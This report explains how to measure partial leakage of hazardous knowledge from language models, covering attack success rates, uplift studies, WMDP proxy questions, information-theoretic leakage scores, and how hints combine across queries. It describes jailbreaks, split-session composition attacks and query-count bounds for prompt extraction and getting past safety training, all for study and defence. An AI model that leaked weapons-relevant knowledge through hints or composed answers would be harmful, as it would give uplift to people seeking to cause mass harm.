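# Measuring how much hazardous knowledge AI models leak through hints, fragments and explained refusals

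## What partial leakage is and what measuring it requires

Partial leakage occurs when a response withholds the full answer but still helps the person who asked get closer to it. The term matters mostly for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to withhold hazardous knowledge, meaning information that would help someone cause serious harm, chiefly with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or with cyberattacks. Researchers do not yet agree on how to measure how much a partial leak helps.

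Someone who refuses to give an answer can still leak part of it by showing its structure, confirming a guess or narrowing the search. Suppose the keeper of a lock refuses to give someone the code. Mentioning that it has four digits shows its structure without revealing any of the digits. Saying "warm" when the asker tries a number confirms a guess. Saying that the first digit is below five narrows the search by ruling out half the possible codes. Language models can leak in the same three ways. A model that declined to give a bread recipe might still list the stages of the work, agree that the asker's ratio of flour to water looked about right, or mention that the loaf contains no yeast.

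Responses to a hazardous request range from full compliance to a bare "no". Explained refusals fall somewhere in between, because giving reasons, naming the thing withheld or offering alternatives can reveal information. For example, someone guarding a four-digit code who says "sorry, I can't, it's my daughter's birthday" has refused to share it but has also cut the possible codes from 10,000 to 366.

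How much a hint helps depends on what the listener already knows. Being told "warm" doesn't help someone who has no guess, but it greatly helps someone deciding between two codes. Any measure of leakage therefore has to account for the listener's knowledge as well as the response, but the usual safety score omits that knowledge.

### The yes-or-no score

That score is the attack success rate (ASR). Researchers send a model a set of harmful requests, often reworded or disguised to get past its training (a "jailbreak"), and a judge marks each response 1 for success or 0 for failure. The ASR is the fraction of attempts marked 1. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for stock phrases of refusal, or another language model (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement*). *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026)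 reviewed 76 papers that attack models to test them and found that 66 reported an ASR.

*ACTR* (2026), a paper on safety across languages, scores a response 1 if it fulfils the malicious intent of the request and 0 if the model refuses. The rule doesn't cover a response that does neither, so the grader has to choose one of the two scores.

Suppose a hundred people ask the keeper for the four-digit code. The keeper never gives anyone the whole code but tells sixty of them the first two digits. A judge who counts only the whole code as a leak reports an attack success rate of zero, while one who counts anything other than a refusal reports 60%. Neither number shows that those sixty people now have only a hundred possible codes to try instead of ten thousand.

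Published judges differ in what they count as a success. Among those that Wan and colleagues tested, the loosest count anything short of a refusal, and the strictest require output that someone could plausibly use to do harm. On the same 520 responses from one model, one judge gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%. Part of that gap was error, since the judge with the higher figure tended to flag refusals that mentioned bombs. But the cutoff for success also matters. With a judge that scored responses from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got an ASR of 4.6% when a score of 3 was enough and 1.3% when only a 5 counted. Partial help would show up in the middle of such a scale, and that information is lost when scores are converted to success or failure.

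Staples, Cook and Hakak (2026) argue in *Measuring the LEAK* that yes-or-no scores fail to capture what leaks when a model complies incompletely. Behind these scores is a habit of equating safety with refusal, which Chouldechova and colleagues observe in most jailbreaking studies. By that standard, a model that refuses but gives away a hint is perfectly safe. Attack success rate (ASR) is still useful as an easy-to-compute estimate of how often a model gives everything away, provided the researchers state what their judge counts as everything.

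### What a measurement has to fix

A measurement of partial leakage is meaningful only if researchers first specify who is asking, what that person already knows and could find elsewhere, what counts as the complete answer, and whether the score covers one response or a history of responses.

A study of partial leakage needs to define who is asking, and "a novice" is too vague to test. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum and maximum level of education. For chemistry, the person must have taken at least one college-level course but not completed a degree in the subject. The paper also distinguishes between helping someone make a plan from scratch and helping them improve a plan they already have. This matters for hints because confirming guesses helps only people who have guesses. A study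 that recruits complete beginners and starts them from a blank page could therefore miss leakage through confirmed guesses altogether.

The baseline is what a person can do without the model under test, and it depends on what they could find elsewhere. If the code is printed on a sticker under the lock, the keeper who reads it out has given away nothing of value. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than with their other tools alone. A weaker model is sometimes used in place of people. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing people who have a search engine and other ordinary tools, the AI system working alone, and people working with the AI system. They add that reports from teams paid to attack models rarely include the first of these, so the uplift goes unmeasured.

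Two common measures of uplift can rank the same tasks differently. Vaccaro and colleagues divide performance with the model by performance without it. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a weak model's success rate from the rate reached with a stronger model's help. Suppose 1 novice in 100 can bake a difficult loaf unaided, and 5 in 100 can bake it after some hints. The ratio is 5 and the difference is 4 percentage points. If hints raise the success rate for an easier loaf from 50 in 100 to 90 in 100, the ratio is only 1.8 but the difference is 40 points. The ratio can never exceed 2 on a task that half the people can already do unaided. When nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning sign of a newly created ability.

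*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects that the word "uplift" presupposes the direction of the effect, when a model might also leave people worse off. It also objects that some researchers use the word for any improvement in performance, while others use it only for dangerous ones. In this report, uplift need not be positive.

Counting the parts of an answer that a response states can understate or overstate how much the response helps, depending on how hard the remaining parts are to supply. Someone who learns three digits of a four-digit code has 75% of the answer by length but only ten codes left to try. Conversely, nine correct steps of a ten-step recipe may be worthless if the missing step is the one at which beginners fail.

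Knowledge can also leak through composition, which means combining several answers, each acceptable alone, into knowledge that none of them contains. Suppose one keeper tells the asker on Monday that the code is a birthday, and on Tuesday a colleague who doesn't know about that remark mentions that everyone in the family was born in June. Each remark might pass inspection alone, but together they leave only thirty possible codes. Scoring each response separately cannot detect this, and scoring a whole history requires a rule for where the history starts and whose conversations it includes.

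### Dual use, and telling silence from ignorance

A dual-use request is one whose answer can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, someone who asks how a combination lock works may be an owner who has forgotten the code or a thief. Refusing to answer would fail the owner, but a full answer could also help the thief. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes such requests as seemingly legitimate but potentially harmful depending on the operational detail. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 to produce safe completions, which help as far as a safety policy allows and leave out the details it forbids. At least one large developer now produces partial answers on purpose, not only when a refusal fails, so an evaluator has to ask how much hazardous information they contain.

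A model that refuses a question may be able to answer it, or it may lack the knowledge, in which case nothing it says can leak the answer. To tell these cases apart, researchers use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training or safeguards, which shows what the model could produce if unrestricted. If even that version fails to answer a question, the restricted version's refusal is no evidence that its safeguards work. Brown and colleagues therefore require that a strong helpful-only model be able to answer every question in their test set.

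### Stand-in questions and what they cost

Nobody can publish a list of real weapons secrets to check which models contain them. Realistic trials, which require closely imitating a malicious actor, may also be "prohibitively dangerous or unethical", according to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft government guideline. So researchers use proxies, and the best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark.

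In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. The questions test hazardous knowledge indirectly, through its precursors, neighbours and components, and the team removed any that its experts flagged as sensitive. According to Li and colleagues, a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but a high score does not show that the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to put the pieces together in order.

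They also checked the proxy against 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. They gave these questions to two models, before and after training meant to erase hazardous knowledge. In both cases accuracy on the private questions was similar to accuracy on the public ones. This is useful evidence that accuracy on the public questions tracks accuracy on more dangerous ones. But both sets are multiple-choice, and the comparison doesn't show whether either tracks what a person could do in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that accuracy on written tasks may not predict laboratory performance.

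The multiple-choice format makes partial leakage harder to measure because the four options narrow the search and give away the form of the answer before the tested model responds. Such a test can detect a hint that moves someone from one option to another, but it is poorly suited to detecting leakage by showing structure. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), three models all picked the right answer to 405 of the biology questions, nearly a third of the set, from the options alone, so a hint could reduce little uncertainty on those questions.

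Models also seldom refuse the questions. Brown and colleagues found that two Claude models from Anthropic, both with strong safety training, answered more than 99.9% of WMDP items without refusing, so the full set is poorly suited to studying what refusals reveal. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* rates a harder test, the Virology Capabilities Test, as substantially more informative. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on its questions in their own specialities. But a written test is still a proxy, and Vaccaro and colleagues would like researchers to show that a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks before anyone relies on it for dissimilar ones. The threshold they suggest, explaining a quarter of the variation, is low.

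### Two views of the risk

One view holds that small hints leak little because they add little to what is already public. The U.S. AI Safety Institute limits its guideline to marginal risk, the additional or novel risk that a model introduces, and gives reasons why this may be small. Serious harm usually takes a chain of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them. Bad actors may already have tools that suit them better, and controls on physical materials may matter far more than anything a chatbot produces. OpenAI's policy, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, is similar. It treats general information as safe unless the response would materially lower the barrier to harm, though the model should still refuse a user who states an intent to harm.

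The other view holds that judging each output alone misses the main risk. Glukhov, Han and colleagues argue in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) that a person can reach a forbidden answer without the model ever producing a forbidden output. They would measure how much the exchange shifts the asker's belief in the correct answer. Brown and colleagues add that real misuse is often spread over separate sessions, each of which looks innocent.

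The two views are partly compatible, since a single hint might be worth almost nothing while a hundred, properly combined, are worth a lot. They conflict over the baseline. Even when a fact is public, a novice might not find it, recognise it or know where it fits. Gupta and colleagues attribute part of the danger to the time, skill and judgement that a model might save someone working from scattered sources. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which tests models on matched versions of a task that differ in the asker's apparent intent, also reports that even abstract answers can be unsafe.

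But composition also takes work from the asker, who has to figure out which innocent questions are worth asking, notice which answers are wrong and fit the rest together. A person who can do all that may not have been a novice to begin with.

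## Measuring how much one answer tells someone

Information theory measures what a person doesn't know by the number of possibilities they still have to search. The unit is the bit, which is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so a search among N equally likely candidates requires log₂ N bits. A four-digit lock code has 10,000 possible values, or 13.3 bits. If the owner mentions that the first digit is below five, 5,000 codes remain, or 12.3 bits, so the hint provides 1 bit. If the owner instead mentions that the code is a birthday, 366 codes remain, or 8.5 bits, so the hint provides 4.8 bits.

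People usually think some candidates are likelier than others, and entropy, the general measure of uncertainty, accounts for this. It is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all candidates, where p is the probability the person gives each one. Someone who gives one code a 90% probability and a second code 10% has an entropy of 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if they thought both were equally likely.

### The same reply to two askers

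An asker with no idea of the code picks one at random and asks whether it is right. A "yes" would give the full 13.3 bits, but the chance of getting one is only 1 in 10,000. A "no" rules out a single code and gives 0.00014 bits. Weighted by probability, the average is about 0.0015 bits. A second asker, who has narrowed the options to that code and one other and considers them equally likely, asks the same question. Either reply reveals the code to this asker, so the answer gives 1 bit, almost 700 times as much.

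The slides for *ORIE 4742*, a course on information theory and Bayesian machine learning, show that a "no" gives more information when fewer possibilities remain. In their example, one player hides a submarine in one of 64 squares and the other fires at one square per turn. The first miss gives 0.0227 bits, and the 48th, fired when 17 squares remain, gives 0.0874. The 48 misses together give 2 bits. A hit on the next shot gives another 4, bringing the total to 6 bits, which is log₂ 64.

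The information in a hint about structure also depends on what the asker already knows. Learning that the code has four digits gives 2 bits to someone who thought three, four, five and six digits equally likely, but nothing to someone who can see the four dials.

### The chance of guessing right first time

The average number of bits leaked can be a poor measure of danger. Suppose one keeper tells every asker the first digit of the code, which is worth 3.3 bits. Another gives the whole code to one asker in eight, chosen at random, and tells the rest nothing, which averages 1.7 bits. Measured by entropy, the first keeper leaks about twice as much. But an asker's chance of opening the lock on the first try is 1 in 1,000 with the first keeper and about 1 in 8 with the second.

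Researchers ran into the same problem in quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that measures how much a program's output reveals about the secrets it handles. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) compares two programs that handle a secret 64 binary digits long. One always outputs the last nine digits. By entropy, it leaks 9 bits, but an attacker with one guess at the whole secret still has only a 1 in 2⁵⁵ chance of being right. The other program sometimes outputs the entire secret, which gives the attacker a better than 1 in 8 chance, yet it counts as safer by entropy.

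In 2009, the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith proposed measuring the attacker's best single guess instead. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) sets out the definition. The vulnerability of a secret is the probability of its most likely value, which is the attacker's chance of guessing right in one try. The evaluator calculates it before the attacker sees any output and again afterwards, averaging over the possible outputs. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the multiplicative leakage, and the log₂ of that ratio is the min-entropy leakage. The keeper who always reveals the first digit multiplies the attacker's chance by 10, a min-entropy leakage of 3.3 bits. The keeper who blurts multiplies it by about 1,250, or 10.3 bits, so this measure reverses the ranking of the two keepers.

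Min-entropy leakage suits hints that confirm a guess or give the whole answer away, because those change how often a first try succeeds. It can miss hints that only shift someone's confidence. For example, suppose an asker is 70% sure of one code and gives 30% to another, and the keeper's hints about which is right are correct two times in three. A hint in favour of the first code raises the asker's belief in it to 82%, and a hint against it lowers that belief to 54%. The asker still tries the first code after either hint and succeeds 70% of the time overall, so the min-entropy leakage is zero, even though entropy falls slightly, by 0.07 bits on average. This matters for language models because their confirmations are often unreliable.

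*Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* warns that this measure can also give odd results. The reply to one random guess at the lock code doubles the chance of success, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. For someone who has narrowed the code to two possibilities, the reply also doubles the chance, from 0.5 to 1. Both count as 1 bit of min-entropy leakage, although only the second person can now open the lock. Additive leakage subtracts the two chances instead of dividing them, which gives 0.0001 for the first person and 0.5 for the second. Researchers measuring uplift face the same choice between a ratio and a difference, and in this example the ratio hides how much more the second person gained.

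### Credit for part of an answer

Smith's measure treats a guess as right or wrong, so it gives no credit for knowing half the code. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) lets the evaluator choose how to score guesses. A gain function, g, defines how much an attacker benefits from each possible guess given each possible secret. G-leakage compares the expected gain from the attacker's best guess before and after seeing the output. The gain function can reward a guess that is close to the secret, a correct guess about part of it or one of its properties, or success within a set number of tries. If only an exact guess is rewarded, g-leakage reduces to min-entropy leakage.

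A gain function that gives a quarter of a point for each correct digit of the four-digit code shows the difference. Someone who knows nothing about the code can expect to get a tenth of the digits right. Once the keeper reveals the first two, the expected share rises to 55%, because the asker knows two digits and can still guess the others. That is a 5.5-fold rise, or 2.5 bits of g-leakage. The same hint raises the chance of guessing the whole code a hundredfold, or 6.6 bits. Which figure an evaluator should use depends on whether half the code is useful to the asker.

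Of the measures so far, g-leakage is the best suited to the partial help that a language model gives, such as a hint that a guess is close ("warm"), a list of a recipe's stages, or a property of the code ("it's a birthday"). But someone has to decide how much credit each gets. Nine correct steps of a ten-step bread recipe score 0.9 if the evaluator gives a tenth of a point for each step, but zero if the evaluator gives credit only when the loaf rises. Choosing between those rules requires knowing about baking, and the same choice for hazardous knowledge requires experts who know where novices fail.

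### Weighting by final belief

Impermissible information leakage (IIL) applies these ideas to language models. Glukhov and colleagues start by comparing how strongly an asker believes in the correct forbidden answer before and after an exchange with a model. This comparison captures changes in confidence, which they would miss if they only checked whether the asker's preferred answer changed from wrong to right. The usual measure of the change is the logarithm of final belief divided by initial belief, called pointwise mutual information.

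That remedy has the same flaw as min-entropy leakage. Glukhov and colleagues compare an asker whose belief in the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9 with one whose belief rises from 0.001 to 0.009. Both beliefs have grown ninefold, so both score 3.17 bits. The first asker now very probably has the answer, while the second still gives it less than one chance in a hundred. To separate the two, Glukhov and colleagues multiply by the final belief:

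IIL = final belief × log₂(final belief ÷ initial belief)

The first asker then scores 2.85 and the second 0.029, a roughly hundredfold difference. The published definition doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. Base 2 gives scores in bits, and natural logarithms would make every score about 31% smaller, so scores from different studies are comparable only if they use the same base.

A plain difference in belief would separate those two askers just as well, since 0.8 is also a hundred times 0.008. The two measures differ when belief rises by the same amount from different starting points. Rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.9 are both differences of 0.4, but the first scores 1.16 bits of IIL and the second only 0.76, even though an asker is much more likely to act on an answer at 0.9. The weighting makes the score reflect the danger better, but an answer still scores higher on IIL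 when it informs someone who knew little than when it reassures someone who was already nearly certain.

IIL also differs from mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Mutual information is the average fall in entropy, so it counts changes in belief about every possible answer, including wrong ones, while IIL counts only changes in belief about the forbidden answer. If a model persuades someone of a wrong answer, the entropy of their beliefs falls, and mutual information treats this as a leak. Glukhov and colleagues regard that outcome as "perfectly acceptable" for the model's provider, because the person has come no closer to the forbidden knowledge.

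This choice makes sense for a safety measure, but it produces strange scores when the final belief is low. A reply that lowers someone's belief in the right answer from 0.25 to 0.125 scores −0.125. A reply that lowers it to zero scores 0, because the score is multiplied by the final belief. The more misleading reply therefore gets the higher score, and an IIL of zero can mean either that the person learned nothing or that they are now certain the right answer is wrong.

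### A quiz question in bits

A quiz asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. A contestant with no idea gives each option a probability of one quarter, which is 2 bits of entropy. The table shows how much information each of three replies gives that contestant.

| What the reply does | Belief in Canberra afterwards | Fall in entropy (bits) | IIL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
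| Rules out one wrong option | 1/3 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Rules out two wrong options | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Gives the answer | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Because the remaining options stay equally likely, IIL here is the fall in entropy multiplied by the final belief. The two measures give the same value for the full answer but different values for the hints. Ruling out two options counts for half of the full answer's value by entropy but only a quarter by IIL. The other three quarters of the IIL come from the step from an even choice to certainty.

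Few real contestants start out evenly split. Many people think the capital is Sydney, so a second contestant might give Sydney 60%, Canberra 20% and the other two cities 10% each. Telling this person that it isn't Sydney raises their belief in Canberra from 0.2 to 0.5, which scores 0.66 bits of IIL, nearly five times the score for telling the first contestant the same thing. Their entropy hardly changes, falling only from 1.57 to 1.50 bits, because they go from favoring a wrong answer to being unsure which of the other three cities is right. Telling them instead that it isn't Perth, to which they gave only 10%, scores 0.03 bits.

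Correcting a mistake can be one of the most valuable hints, but a measure based on entropy alone can give it almost no weight. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone address a related problem in computer security. They point out that attackers often rely on side information that is inaccurate, misleading or out of date, much of it from social networks and forums, and they propose a version of the min-entropy measure that accounts for the attacker's actual beliefs. A similar problem arises when a language model corrects a user's false assumption before refusing to go further. How much that refusal leaks depends on how firmly the user held the assumption, which the text of the refusal doesn't show.

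### What the score needs and what it leaves out

Calculating IIL requires a known correct answer and an asker whose beliefs can be expressed as numbers. Glukhov and colleagues meet both requirements by using questions from the WMDP benchmark and a small language model as the asker. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, so an evaluator can show it a question and read off the probabilities of the four options. An evaluator can't do this with a person, whose stated confidence may not match what they would do. An IIL score from a small model measures what that model learned, but a novice might have learned more or less from the same replies.

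The choice of asker also limits the score, because IIL can never exceed log₂(1 ÷ initial belief). An asker who starts at one quarter can gain 2 bits, and one who starts at 0.86 can gain only 0.22. High starting points are realistic. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that four open models scored between 78% and 86% on WMDP's biology questions and between 65% and 77% on its chemistry questions. Accuracy over a whole test isn't the same as belief about one question, but someone who consulted one of these models first would have little left to learn from another model about most of the set. The resulting low IIL would support the view that such hints add little to what is freely available, but it could equally mean that the questions are too easy for IIL to detect a leak that matters.

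The multiple-choice format can raise the starting belief as well. In *Deep Ignorance*, always picking the longest option got 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. An asker who gave the correct option a starting belief of 46% because of its length could gain at most 1.1 bits, so the measured leak would be smaller than for someone who saw the question without options.

A model that answers correctly from the options alone may still be using knowledge of the subject, though. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of a question whose options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model that never sees the question might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling, which takes some knowledge of the subject. *BenchMarker* therefore asks models to guess the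 missing question as well as answer it, and treats a correct answer as a shortcut only when the guessed question doesn't match the real one.

*Deep Ignorance* tried a harder format, cloze, on 1,076 of the biology questions. The model never sees the options side by side. Instead, the evaluator measures how well the model predicts the text of each answer separately, adjusts for length, and takes the best-scoring answer. The two formats can give different results. The team trained some models on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Tampering with those models' internal signals then raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but not their cloze scores. The team suspects that the models had become better at multiple choice without regaining the missing knowledge. Similarly, a rise in belief in a leakage test could come partly from a reply that makes the wrong options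 easier to spot.

Even without these shortcuts, offering four options lets a person recognize an answer they might not have found on their own. Someone who can pick the right oven temperature out of four may not know that temperature matters, and may still be unable to bake the loaf. Dropping the options doesn't fully solve the problem, because a recipe has many acceptable versions. Glukhov and colleagues allow for this in their general definition, which adds up the score over every answer that counts as forbidden. Multiple choice is the special case with only one such answer. But the total depends on how finely the evaluator divides the answers. If an asker gives one chance in eight to each of two equally good recipes and a reply convinces them of the first, the score is 3 bits. An evaluator who counts the two recipes as a single answer gets 2 bits from the same reply.

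Finally, a score in bits doesn't depend on how much harm a fact makes possible. An asker who goes from one chance in four to certainty gains 2 bits, whether the question is about the capital of Australia or a dangerous pathogen. A high IIL on the WMDP questions, which are only proxies, therefore doesn't show how much the knowledge would help someone do damage. A gain function could in principle give more weight to more dangerous facts, but people who understand the weapons would have to set the weights.

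## What theory says about many answers and about refusals

The leakage scores of single answers need not add up to the leakage from all of them together. For example, the contestant who thinks Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth are equally likely to be the capital of Australia might get two hints. One is that the name has an even number of letters, which leaves Canberra and Sydney. The other is that it contains a "b", which leaves Canberra and Melbourne. Either hint alone raises the contestant's belief in Canberra from one quarter to one half and scores 0.5 bits of impermissible information leakage (IIL), which weights the rise in belief by the final belief. Together the hints leave only Canberra and score 2 bits, twice the sum of their separate scores.

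The joint score can also be lower than the sum. If both hints rule out the same two cities, a contestant learns nothing from the second, so the pair scores 0.5 bits instead of 1.

Scoring the hints in order can still give the wrong total. The even-letters hint scores 0.5 bits, and the letter-b hint then takes the contestant from one half to certainty, which scores 1 bit. The total is 1.5 bits instead of 2 because the rise from one quarter to one half got only half weight, as the contestant was still unsure at that point. To score a whole conversation correctly, an evaluator has to compare the belief at the end with the belief at the start.

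The same problem arises in databases. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) describe asking a medical database how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Each answer is a total over a large group, but subtracting the second from the first reveals whether X has the trait. They also state a general law that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy, whatever technique the database's owner uses.

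### A limit on total leakage

Glukhov and colleagues propose a standard for language models called information censorship. The provider chooses a number of questions, k, and a maximum leakage. A defence meets the standard if the expected IIL from k answers stays at or below that maximum for any k questions the asker picks and any prior beliefs within a stated set.

Nobody can check every combination of k questions, so Glukhov and colleagues try to derive the limit for many answers from a limit for one. They assume that an asker can open a new session for each question, which means the defence can't rely on remembering the earlier ones. Their composition theorem is:

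leakage from k answers ≤ k × (limit for one answer) + dependence term

The dependence term covers replies that are informative only in combination. Suppose one keeper announces a random digit, and a colleague adds that digit to the first digit of the lock code and announces the last digit of the sum. Neither announcement alone reveals anything about the code, but anyone who hears both can subtract to get its first digit. The dependence term measures how much the replies reveal about each other once the true answer is known. It is zero when the true answer determines every reply, as with the two quiz hints, which both follow from the spelling of "Canberra".

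### Checking the theorem against the two hints

With a dependence term of zero and a limit of 0.5 bits per answer, the theorem caps the total leakage from the two quiz hints at 1 bit, but together they leak 2 bits.

The theorem limits expected leakage, so the result depends on which replies go into the average. The published definition averages over the replies the model gives. A model that knows the capital gives the same two hints every time, so the averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 2, and the theorem fails.

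The proof in the paper's appendix averages over the replies the asker expects, given the asker's uncertainty. A contestant split evenly between four cities expects to hear "even" only half the time, and hearing "odd" would rule out Canberra and score zero. Averaged this way, each hint leaks 0.25 bits and the two together leak 0.5, so the theorem holds exactly.

But the cap fails again if the contestant already knows that the capital isn't Perth. With three cities left, the contestant expects to hear "even" two times in three, and that reply raises the belief in Canberra from one third to one half. Each hint now leaks 0.195 bits on average, so the cap for two hints is 0.39 bits, but together they leak 0.53.

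The error is in the last step of the proof, which works only if a certain sum is zero or more. That step takes the sum over all possible answers, which makes it the ordinary mutual information between the replies, and mutual information can't be negative. But IIL includes only forbidden answers, and their part of the sum can be negative.

The theorem holds if we widen the set of prior beliefs to include every belief that an asker could hold after hearing the earlier answers. For example, a contestant who has heard the even-letters hint gives Canberra a probability of one half, and the letter-b hint then scores 1. If the set includes that contestant's belief, the limit for one answer must be at least 1, so the limit for two answers rises to 2, which is the amount the two hints leak together.

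Under the proof's averaging, that condition is enough whenever the replies are independent given the true answer. The same appendix contains a chain rule that splits the leakage from two answers into what the first leaks by itself and what the second adds for someone who has already heard the first. If the set of prior beliefs includes that asker's beliefs, each part stays within the limit for one answer. The result limits only the average leakage, so a particular conversation can leak more.

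An evaluator therefore can't establish a limit on how much a series of answers leaks by testing each answer on an asker who knows nothing. The tests also have to include askers who already know part of the information.

### A defence that answers at random

Glukhov and colleagues give an example of a defence that could meet the standard. They adapt randomised response, a technique that protects the privacy of people who answer sensitive survey questions. The model gives its real reply with a fixed probability and otherwise returns an empty string or some other safe text. The probability is the allowed leakage divided by the worst-case leakage from one real reply. If the worst case is 1 bit and the provider allows 0.05 bits, the model gives its real reply 5% of the time.

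The model stays silent purely at random, so the asker learns nothing from an empty reply. If it went silent only when its answer was dangerous, the asker could infer from the silence that the answer was dangerous.

If empty replies are useless to a legitimate user, a model that answers 5% of the time is 5% as useful as before. Stricter versions reduce usefulness further. To keep the total leak at 0.05 bits over ten questions, the provider can allow only 0.005 bits for each, so the model answers one question in 200. The repair to the composition theorem also makes the model answer less often. In the quiz, if every contestant starts from nothing, the worst case for a single hint is 0.5 bits and the model can answer 10% of the time. Once the set includes contestants who have already heard a hint, the worst case doubles and the rate halves to 5%.

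No company could sell a chatbot like this, and the defence is cruder than necessary because it applies the rate set by the most dangerous possible question to every question. A separate result shows that, under any defence that meets the standard, a legitimate user can learn no more than the sum of three amounts: the allowed leakage, whatever the user would still not know after learning the forbidden answer, and whatever the reply reveals about answers that aren't forbidden.

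An owner who has forgotten the code to a lock wants exactly what a thief wants, so the second amount is zero. Beyond the allowed leakage, the owner can learn only about wrong codes. The code reveals nothing about who invented the combination lock, so the cap hardly restricts someone who wants to know that. The unavoidable loss of useful information therefore falls on dual-use requests.

### Bits leaked per query

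Another way to describe the risk from many answers is to ask how many an attacker needs. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, treat an attack as a search for a hidden target. They measure the mutual information between the target and everything the model shows in response to one query, and they state a minimum:

number of queries ≥ log₂(1 ÷ error) ÷ bits leaked per query

The error in this formula is the chance of failure the attacker will accept. An attacker who accepts a 1% chance needs at least 6.6 bits, or 67 queries if each one leaks a tenth of a bit.

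Kaneko and Baldwin tested the relation on seven models with three kinds of attack: extracting a developer's hidden instructions, getting past safety training, and recovering text that researchers had trained a model to forget. They report that attacks took about a thousand queries when attackers saw only the model's answers. Adding the probabilities that the model gave to each word or word fragment cut this to about a hundred, and showing its full written reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

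On a plot of queries against bits leaked, with both on logarithmic scales, attacks that adapted to each reply had slopes between −0.97 and −1.03 for the seven models. A slope of −1 means that halving the leakage doubles the number of queries. Attacks that only reworded a fixed request showed no such pattern, with slopes from −0.32 to 0.26. The paper reports that none of the adaptive slopes differed significantly from −1, but its results list one exception, DeepSeek-R1, with a p-value of 0.039. One such value is unsurprising among more than a dozen tests.

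### Testing the query bound

The formula gives the wrong number of queries in a simple case. Suppose the target is the answer to a yes-or-no question, both answers are equally likely, and the model's reply reveals the target exactly. The reply leaks 1 bit, and the search is over after one query. But according to the formula, the search needs seven queries for an error of 1%, ten for an error of 0.1%, and infinitely many for an error of zero.

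The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that links a guesser's error rate to the information the guesser still lacks. For a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, a guesser who is wrong 1% of the time can still lack up to 0.08 bits, so the replies must have supplied at least 0.92. The correct minimum number of queries is therefore 0.92 divided by the bits leaked per query. One query can be enough if each reply leaks a full bit, but at least ten are needed if each leaks a tenth of a bit. Kaneko and Baldwin correctly note that the missing information is less than log₂(1 ÷ error), but it doesn't follow that the replies must have supplied at least that much, as they conclude. Their bound would require 67 queries at a tenth of a bit each.

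For larger secrets, their paper also gives a version of Fano's inequality that does hold. With K equally likely possibilities, the minimum is:

number of queries ≥ ((1 − error) × log₂ K − 1) ÷ bits leaked per query

A four-digit lock code has 10,000 possibilities. If each reply reveals one digit, which is 3.3 bits, this formula gives 3.7 queries for a 1% error. The asker therefore needs four queries, which is correct for a four-digit code.

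The simpler formula ignores the size of the secret, so the minimum it gives can be too low or too high. For the same code, it gives a minimum of two queries at a 1% error, which is true but too low to be very useful. At an error of one in a million it gives six, which is too high because four replies reveal the whole code with certainty.

### When the scaling law survives

In both correct versions of the law, the minimum number of queries is still inversely proportional to the bits leaked per query. The slopes near −1 support that relationship but don't test the role of log₂(1 ÷ error). Kaneko and Baldwin also found that no adaptive attack needed fewer queries than the minimum their formula gives. This doesn't show that the formula gives a true minimum, because real attacks can need many more queries than the best possible one.

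In the appendix, Kaneko and Baldwin assume that every reply is unreliable, meaning that the model could give it whatever the target's value. No number of replies can then reveal that value with certainty. The number needed grows logarithmically as the allowed error shrinks, with each tenfold cut in the error requiring roughly the same number of extra replies.

Even then, the stated minimum can be too high. For example, a keeper might answer a yes-or-no question correctly two times in three, with independent errors. Each reply then leaks 0.08 bits, so the formula requires at least 82 replies for a 1% error rate. But an asker who goes with the majority of 49 replies is wrong only 0.8% of the time.

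These calculations also hold only if the errors are independent. A language model that is wrong about a fact may repeat the same wrong answer however often someone asks, and counting its replies then only makes the asker more confident in that answer.

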